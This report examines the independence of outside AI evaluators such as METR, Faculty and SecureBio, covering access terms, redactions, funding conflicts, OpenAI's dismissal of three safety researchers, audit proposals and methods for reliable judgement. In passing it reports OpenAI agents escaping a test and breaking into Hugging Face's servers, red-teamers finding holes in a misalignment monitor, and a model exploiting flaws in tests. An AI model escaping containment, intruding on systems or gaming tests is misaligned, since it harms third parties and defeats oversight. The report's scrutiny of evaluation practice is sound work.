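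On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. According to Clubic, the six have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague. They may not see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers. They also may not normally see the models' architecture, because METR may work for other developers and Anthropic fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a risk question really requires them.

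Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly that it finds the redactions excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The team must keep its work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may also prevent the METR researchers best placed to spot a mistake from seeing the evidence.

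Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers:

1. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions with whatever access Anthropic grants, and publish only with its permission. SecureBio is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after which Anthropic may consider giving it more access and freedom.
2. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without permission, subject to the same narrow redactions as METR's embedded team.
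3. In the highest tier, which so far contains only METR, they also get nearly the access of an employee.

Anthropic says newer partners start in a lower tier so that it can check whether they can keep a secret and do the work. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but Anthropic also decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the lowest tier has a reason to avoid annoying it. The evaluators whose reports Anthropic can block are also those with the least public record, whom readers most need to be able to judge.

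The table applies the five questions from the start of this report to three of METR's arrangements and to Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture and its AI subsidiary, Faculty.

| | METR's review, May 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | METR's embedded team | Accenture and Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose it?** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
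| **Who pays it?** | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| **What may it see?** | The risk report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Not settled in October |
| **Who controls what it publishes?** | Anthropic could redact or veto | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything not public | METR, but Anthropic may redact narrow categories | Not settled in October |
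| **Who can check its work?** | Readers, where it relies on the public report | Hardly anyone outside Anthropic | Depends on how much Anthropic redacts | Not settled in October |

METR's terms for publication improved within months, but Anthropic decided them in every case. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. Anthropic kept inviting METR after the May review, which is some evidence that it was not looking for leniency in this case.

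### What the November redactions cost readers

METR's study of Anthropic's pace came out three weeks after the embedded arrangement began, but under older and less favourable terms. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report, Anthropic could redact any information not already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

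METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. According to thezvi, the redacted parts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported that it had found no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, so readers have to accept or reject that finding without seeing the reasons for it.

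METR said the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such important questions. This is partly because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. If Anthropic had hidden a single clear measurement, readers would only need to trust METR to report it honestly. But METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine the evidence, so readers also have to trust METR's interpretation. Another competent team might have interpreted the same files differently.

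Anthropic redacted the details to protect commercial secrets and because they could help other developers go faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish added that this would worsen the risks METR worries about, and called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

His argument is plausible, since a method that doubles one company's pace would presumably help its competitors too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, as he acknowledged, and outsiders can't tell how many of them the safety argument alone would justify. A third party with access to the full text could judge that. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a redacted report and giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. A regulator who had read the full report could tell the public whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusion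 without revealing that evidence.

Some redactions matter much more than others. When a reader asked whether METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 was complete, Sato, a METR employee, listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. So a statement that a report "contains redactions" is of little use unless the evaluator is also allowed to say how much its findings depend on the redacted material.

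The embedded team's narrower categories may not solve the problem. A study of Anthropic's pace needs details of its training and computing power, which Anthropic regards as trade secrets, according to Clubic. The next comparable report will show whether Anthropic's new terms let METR explain more.

### When the developer pays

Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator, according to Reuters. Accenture had bought Faculty earlier in the year. Clubic reports that the work will include simulated attacks on Anthropic's models, tests of their safeguards and evaluations of their alignment. It also reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase. Yet Anthropic requires that an evaluator own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money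 or operations. It says that the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell services based on Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. If a neutral fund paid for Accenture's evaluations, Accenture would no longer rely on Anthropic for that income, but it would still have an interest in selling Claude-based services. Suppose a consultancy earns $5 million a year from evaluating a model and $200 million from helping clients adopt it. Even if a public fund paid the $5 million, an evaluation that frightened clients away would lose the consultancy far more than that.

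One argument in Accenture's favour is that, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, it could survive losing any AI developer as a client, which a small specialist firm might not. But the accounting scandals of the early 2000s show why size is an imperfect protection. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners in Houston who handled Enron's account. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture would raise this objection too if the same managers were responsible for both the evaluations and the sales.

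Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that an evaluator is useless unless the public trusts its reports, and that it therefore has to be independent and transparent. Readers could judge Faculty by that standard if the companies published the contract, including the fee, the rules on publication and any separation between Faculty's evaluators and Accenture's sales staff.

METR relies on donations and free tokens instead. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided the tokens. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counts philanthropic grants as under an evaluator's own control for as long as they last, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. If Anthropic took offence and withdrew its tokens, METR could therefore still pay its staff, but some of its testing would become more expensive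 or impossible.

### The negotiations over editorial control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two anonymous people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were demanding strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

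Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had already worked with that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new firms, it keeps the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't asking for the right to approve full reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators say whether the redactions were major.

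The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's reply matches the tiers it announced a week later, in which METR can publish freely and SecureBio can't. OpenAI's reply rules out a right to approve the full text, but extensive redactions could have much the same effect. Reuters also saw an existing contract of a kind that AI companies use with some evaluators. It bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so its effect depends greatly on who decides what is confidential. One person with experience of these dealings told Reuters that information a developer considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

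The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. As evaluators gain access to more secrets, they become more attractive targets for hackers.

Two of the precautions under discussion would have serious side effects. If the developer's employees observed embedded evaluators at work, an employee who wanted to tell an evaluator about a problem would have to do so in front of a colleague or find a way to avoid the observer. Preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would make leaks to a competitor less likely, but the evaluators could no longer compare how two companies handle the same problem. They would also depend more heavily on the company that had let them in.

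Evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's stated position overlaps with theirs. The company says assessors should control their findings, and both sides should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and agree on access before testing starts. The main disagreement is over who decides what counts as sensitive.

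### OpenAI's investigation and the three dismissals

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Reuters, their researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, which they knew the subject well enough to notice. The researchers praised OpenAI for eventually providing good access, but if they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have based their report on incomplete records.

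OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. A developer's comments can correct real mistakes, so evaluators can reasonably accept some of them. Changes of emphasis are harder to assess, because two reports with the same facts can leave a reader with different levels of concern.

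OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. It accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by giving material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The reports did not identify the information or the organisation.

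Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing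 them.

OpenAI answered on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to give specifics, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

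Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers have an interest in being seen as whistleblowers, and OpenAI has one in being seen to enforce its rules fairly. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it is protecting. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because people who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it. An evaluator with full access to a company's files still needs employees to explain which ones matter. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator.

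Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That had not visibly happened by late October. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. This is only weak evidence that the working relationship continued, because some or all of the exercise may have taken place before the dismissals. OpenAI also promised on 9 October to embed outside assessors, and said it was completing contracts that it would announce within weeks.

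### Depending on the developer's goodwill

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She argued that without common standards, developers control the access evaluators depend on, which gives developers leverage over what evaluators report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites earlier work that similarly argues that researchers who rely on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might threaten their future access, even if nobody censors them.

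METR and Redwood have confirmed part of this. They said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. Few evaluators are so candid, and the admission makes their report easier to interpret. It also shows that an evaluator can have an interest in pleasing a developer even if the developer doesn't pay it. Suppose a blunt report raises the chance of losing access from 5% to 25%. An evaluator who believes its next five reports could prevent serious harm may decide that softening a few sentences is the responsible choice, and this reason is stronger for evaluators who care more about safety.

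According to Clubic, critics including David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argue that METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the same AI safety movement. METR replies that the large developers don't fund it. That addresses financial dependence, but people who share a movement's assumptions may still overlook the same things.

The evaluators' best reply is what they have published. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in November it judged it plausible that the company had crossed one of its own thresholds. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would probably have written neither. But both cases were fairly mild tests of METR's independence, because in the first it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and in the second McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Neither case shows what would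 happen if METR wanted to publish a conclusion that Anthropic firmly rejected and that could delay an important model.

Evaluators can also reply that refusing the developers' terms would be worse today, because they would have to rely on public models and published documents. METR, for example, could not have found out how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving. This is a good reason to accept imperfect terms while no law guarantees access, though it doesn't show that relying on developers' goodwill is better than having such a law.

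### What pledges and laws require

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. Trump has called the one-page accord "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that the accord did not specify how to conduct the reviews. A developer could therefore claim to honour it by paying an evaluator that it had picked itself and keeping the right to approve the report.

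California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It doesn't define who counts as independent, so a developer can comply by naming a firm that depends on the developer. Disclosure is still useful because readers can give an assessment less weight if they learn that no outsider took part.

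Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it also means that developers benefit if the shortage continues.

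### Five proposed designs

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers the most detailed plan, in which private auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and examine the whole company instead of single models. It grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess the company's risks more broadly. Only at Level 4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, and Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

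The levels would help readers because "independently audited" can mean anything from an afternoon with a public model to months inside the company. The contributors also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. For example, METR's May 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR had to point out that it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

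The plan's weak point is that a company would normally pay its own auditor. To limit the resulting bias, the paper proposes disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It adds that other ways of paying "should also be urgently explored". It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, would deal with the bias more directly. Several contributors have a stake in the plan because they work for organisations that might conduct or insure such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, although being named on the paper doesn't imply that they endorse all of it.

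The AEF-1 standard, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, is more modest and sets minimum conditions for calling a particular evaluation independent. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model any question, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. METR's November study would do well on access and time but less well on presentation, because Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could show.

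AEF-1 assumes that an evaluator already has enough access for someone to assess the arrangement, so it can expose bad terms but can't secure access for evaluators who have none. It also covers only a single evaluation, so a developer could meet every condition one year and invite no evaluators the next.

Under a licensing system, the government would set safety goals and license private bodies to check whether developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, described such a system in 2019, and Kalkar and colleagues call the licensed bodies independent verification organizations. Competition should encourage these bodies to invent better tests than a ministry would. But if developers choose which body to hire, the bodies may compete by being lenient, as rating agencies might. The government can revoke a lax body's licence only if it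 notices the laxness, and when the danger is a rare catastrophe, good and bad verifiers can have identical records for years. In some versions, developers that pass the check also get protection against lawsuits, which would make a lenient verifier even more valuable to them.

Insurers have a better reason to be accurate, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. After Enron's collapse, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that companies insure their accounts against errors and that the insurers, not the companies, hire the auditors. AI developers could likewise be required to buy liability insurance, and their insurers would send in evaluators before setting the price. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that, as a first step, governments quickly settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.

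Like Grossman's warranties, this would work best for limited harms, especially frequent ones, because insurers can learn from past claims. It would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, and the insurer doesn't know whether the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The difference changes the insurer's expected payout by $9 million a year, so it won't spend more than that to find out. But the difference changes the total expected damage by $4.5 billion a year, so even an honest insurer has too little at stake to pay for the evaluation the public needs.

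Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, don't have to sell anything to the companies they test. They can also use secret intelligence about how attackers work, which a private auditor would rarely see. But the British institute still relies on agreements with developers to test unreleased models. Governments may also want their own country's AI companies to succeed, or may change their view of AI risk after an election.

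Most countries could not test the leading models alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines three joint exercises by ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili and designed new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran a model. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects, in which teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it achieved partial independence at most. A government that wants its own verdict on an AI model therefore has to be able to run the tests itself, and it needs a right of access to the model that the developer can't withdraw.

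## Procedures that make judgement-dependent results more reliable

Even a government that can test any model it likes needs people to decide how many points a model earns for a partly completed break-in. Independent evaluators have fewer reasons to judge badly, but they still misread questions, see what they expect to see and disagree with each other. Researchers in other fields have developed procedures that reduce such errors, though little of the evidence for them comes from AI. Evaluators with a stake in the result can use most of these procedures too.

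### Writing the decision rule first

To set a decision rule, an evaluator writes down before the test which results will lead to which conclusion. Without such a rule, testers can move a model across a threshold by keeping or dropping refused and crashed runs, as with the model that succeeded in 12 of 100. They can't do this if they have already committed to counting refusals as failures and rerunning every crash.

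The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large heart-disease trials with US government funding. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Researchers on the 25 later trials publicly registered their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of those trials found such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 did find a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers could have presented as the main outcome if they had not registered one. The comparison was observational, and ordinary care also improved over those decades, which left new treatments less room to help.

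A rule does little unless someone compares it with the published result. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly. A developer could also run a test privately, see the score and then write a rule the model is sure to satisfy. To prevent this, an outside evaluator can hold back some tasks until the developer has handed over its rule.

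Testers can't fix their prompts in advance, but they can decide beforehand when to stop trying to improve the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a cyber test in which Britain's AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound. A stricter rule would let evaluators rule out a capability only if each of the last two doublings of the budget had added less than, say, 2 percentage points to the score.

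### Wording that doesn't suggest the answer

People's answers depend partly on the options they are given. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked Germans how much television they watched each day. For one group, the longest option was "more than two and a half hours", and 16% chose it. For the other group, the shortest option was "up to two and a half hours", and 38% chose one of several longer options. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was normal.

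In Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", which was a strong hint of this kind. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted neutral wording for the question about abilities "we don't expect to see", and a description of what access each respondent had to the model and for how long.

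When people can enter any percentage, those who think something practically impossible may write 1% out of habit. The difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters a great deal for a claim of "very low" risk, so the form should let people answer as "1 in ...".

Answers can differ unexpectedly even when questions are carefully worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them, and asked separately about speed and value. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard adds little value if the project hardly needed it. The median respondent claimed a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of those questions produced different answers, although METR had designed them to yield roughly the same one.

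A company that wants a particular answer can try several wordings of a question on a few colleagues and use the one that gives the most convenient answer. It gains nothing from this if it has to publish the results for every wording it tried. The company can also ask a random half of the respondents how likely it is that the model *can* do the job, and the other half how likely it is that the model *cannot*. If the first half average 5% and the second half average 80%, the second half's answers imply a 20% chance that the model can do the job, so the change in wording has raised the estimate from 5% to 20%.

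### Anonymous answers and the same follow-up for everyone

An employee may hesitate to give an answer that would delay her colleagues' launch if her manager will see her name next to it. In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed experiments on embarrassing subjects such as drug use and found that people admit to more when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks. Wanting to please an employer is different from embarrassment, but privacy should help there too.

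In a group of 16, anyone who knows the office can work out who wrote what, even with names removed, if the form asks for team, seniority and years of service. An outside evaluator can collect the answers and pass on only totals, or a list of answers without those details.

Follow-up conversations correct misunderstandings, but they bias the result if the company holds them only with people who gave unwelcome answers. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees believe a model has crossed a threshold and 80 believe it has not, and that a tenth of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The company will receive 26 "crossed" answers, 18 from people who believe it and 8 from people who ticked it by mistake. If it questions only those 26 people, it will remove the 8 mistakes and report 18. If it questions everyone, it will also find the 2 people who ticked "not crossed" by mistake and report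 20, the true number.

New York's schools provide some evidence that this matters in practice, since much of the score-raising disappeared when the state stopped them from re-marking only the exams that had narrowly failed. Newspapers had just exposed the practice, though, so the ban may not explain the whole drop. A company can get round a promise of equal follow-up by having managers talk informally with dissenters before the official questions go out. That is harder if the outside evaluator has already stored everyone's first answer.

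### Hiding the model and the stakes

Blinding reduces bias that assessors don't notice in themselves, and clinical trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors show that this bias is real. In a rape case in the American state of Georgia, two DNA analysts who knew that another defendant had testified against the suspect concluded that the suspect could have contributed to a mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, gave the same evidence to 17 other analysts without this background. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four called the sample inconclusive. This is a single case, and the laboratories may have had different rules, but DNA analysis is regarded as more objective than any AI evaluation, so AI evaluations may be at least as vulnerable to this bias.

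In an AI evaluation, someone who takes no part in the scoring could remove the model's name, the threshold and the commissioner's name from the test logs, then mix in logs from older models, competitors' models and human volunteers. The assessors would score all the logs before learning where each came from. Including older models makes it harder for assessors to guess what is at stake, and those models' scores should match the scores from earlier rounds if the scoring standard has not changed.

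Assessors can recognise a model by its habits even when its name is hidden, so after the assessment the evaluator should ask them to guess which model wrote each answer, and publish how often they were right. If they guessed no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. Staff who use a new model every day can't judge it blind, but colleagues from another team can read its logs without being told which model produced them.

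### Questions with known answers

An expert's general accuracy can be tested even though nobody can check their estimate of a rare catastrophe. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Alongside the real questions, each expert answers ten or more questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know. For each one, the expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

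Cooke first scores whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges about as often as it should. In a simplified version, suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer in 8 out of 10 cases. A perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse 26% of the time, so there is little reason to doubt this one. If another expert's ranges contain the truth in only 4 out of 10 cases, a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse about once in 6,800 attempts. The second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight in the combined answer, and can give no weight to experts whose first score is too low.

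Colson and Cooke (2017) re-examined 33 such exercises in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. They used some of the known-answer questions to set the experts' weights, then tested the combined answers on the rest. In most of the exercises, the weighted answers beat a simple average of the experts' answers. Cooke was assessing his own method, and in 2008 Robert Clemen had doubted that its advantage would hold on questions not used to set the weights. The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for weighting them, because organisers learn who is overconfident however they combine the answers.

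An AI company could have one team run a new model on 20 tasks and keep the results secret, then ask other staff to predict which tasks the model completed. If the staff predict that it completed 30% and it actually completed 50%, they underestimate the model, so their opinion about whether it can replace a colleague deserves less weight if they say it can't.

Accurate predictions are only a weak reason to trust an assessor, though poor ones are a good reason for distrust. Employees with a stake in the result have good reason to be honest about the 20 predictions they know someone will check, but they can still slant the one answer that nobody will check. The organisers can also choose easy tasks, which make everyone look accurate. Someone who predicts next week's test results well may still be unable to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

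### Separate scoring and Cohen's kappa

When two graders discuss a case before they score it, the more senior or more confident one often decides the score. If they score separately and write down their marks before any discussion, the evaluator can see how much they disagree. A third person then settles the disagreements, preferably without knowing who gave which mark. Doctors in several countries read breast scans this way. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled the studies and found that adding a second reader, with arbitration of disagreements, increased the number of cancers detected and reduced the number of women called back.

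The raw rate of agreement exaggerates how far two graders share a standard, because they will often agree by luck. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, which he called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders judge whether a model's answers are safe. They agree on 85% of the answers, and each passes 80%. If each passed 80% at random, both would pass 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance agreement that the graders achieved, which here is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

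With 200 answers, these rates mean that both graders pass 145, both fail 25, and each fails 15 that the other passes. Each grader therefore reports 40 unsafe answers, but only 25 of those answers are the same. A kappa of 0.53 is tolerable for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but poor for deciding whether a particular plan of attack would work.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is as well as on how often the graders agree. If they still agreed on 85% of the answers but each passed only half, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Textbook labels such as "moderate" for 0.53 are conventions that don't adjust for how common each verdict is. With 200 answers, the 0.53 estimate also has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way.

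Graders can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because they may share a bias or have trained together until they read the marking scheme the same way. The adjudicator should therefore check a random sample of the cases on which they agreed. An evaluator can also raise kappa by adding obvious cases, so the evaluator should publish the kappa for the borderline cases alone.

Reviewers can skew a result by checking only successes or only failures. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and removing those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. The correction was justified, and publishing both figures lets readers see how much it changed the estimate. But models also fail because a file is missing or the marking is unfair,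 so checking only successes will bias scores downward.

### A second team, and a check against what happened

A single team can follow all these procedures and still have made a bad choice at the start. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 psychologists, repeated 100 published experiments and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals. The effects in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals.

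When an evaluation concludes that a model lacks a capability, a second team can check the result by trying to elicit that capability. If the second team uses the first team's prompts and software, it will mostly repeat the first team's mistakes. A model that failed because of poor scaffolding, for example, will fail again. The second team should therefore build its own set-up without knowing the first result. If it also fails to elicit the capability, the conclusion becomes more credible only to the extent that the team tried something different. A developer can weaken the check by giving the second team much less time than the first, such as three days instead of three months.

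Staff opinion needs to be checked against measurements. METR's 2025 trial timed programmers who believed that AI had made them faster and found that they were slower with it. In its later survey, METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In a third case, AI agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

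METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards thinking they had learned from its earlier findings to distrust their impressions. If so, showing assessors their own past errors would improve their judgement. But METR accepts that its staff may have overcorrected, or may do work for which AI is less useful.

METR also asked people to estimate their gains for three dates. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR would like to ask the same people again. If their later answers match their forecasts, that would show they are consistent but not that they are right, since someone who always doubles the true figure is also consistent.

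Another idea is to measure what AI is worth to people. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considered this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit and partly because some answers exceeded the person's estimated pay. It suggested actually taking the tools away from some respondents for a month, which would give everyone a reason to answer seriously.

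Companies can choose a flattering measurement as easily as a flattering question. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per developer but called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. In March 2026, 130 of its employees gave a median estimate that Claude Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. To its credit, the company said it thought the real number was a bit lower. Such comparisons would be more reliable if the company named the measurement before running the survey.

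### Reporting the result under every defensible choice

Even skilled analysts with no stake in the answer can get very different results from the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues showed this in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 teams (61 analysts) the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

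The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight tendency in the opposite direction, to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used different statistical models and adjusted for different variables, such as a player's position or league. Differences in the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other teams' ratings of their methods did not explain the variation in results. The two highest estimates were very imprecise, so the full range overstates how far apart most teams were.

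Anyone who wanted a particular answer to the red-card question could have found a reputable team that honestly reached it, and a reader who saw only that team's paper would have found nothing wrong with it. The study used one data set and one question, so the spread of results may differ in AI evaluations, but these evaluations involve at least as many choices.

When a result depends on judgement, an evaluator can publish it under every choice that a competent person might defend. For example, three ways of counting refusals and crashes, two kinds of scaffolding and two marking schemes give 12 results. If all 12 are below the threshold, the choices don't affect the conclusion. If nine are below it and the three above it all come from the same scaffolding, then people should argue about that scaffolding. Nine out of 12 does not mean a 75% chance that the model is below the threshold, because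 the evaluator didn't pick the 12 combinations at random.

METR's study of Anthropic's pace is a partial example, since it gave the range of its estimates across different analyses, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also did this in a small way in its survey of technical workers. It published a points system for suspicious answers, such as three points for claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general, and excluded the 10 of 359 respondents who scored more than five. When it moved the cut-off, most of its main results held, though the median gain in speed could change.

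A developer can abuse the method by adding weak variants. If it adds 12 results from weak prompts, it can report that 21 of 24 are below the threshold. When the aim is to rule out crossing the threshold, the highest credible result is therefore more informative than the count. A critic of the developer should also be able to add choices to the list before testing begins.

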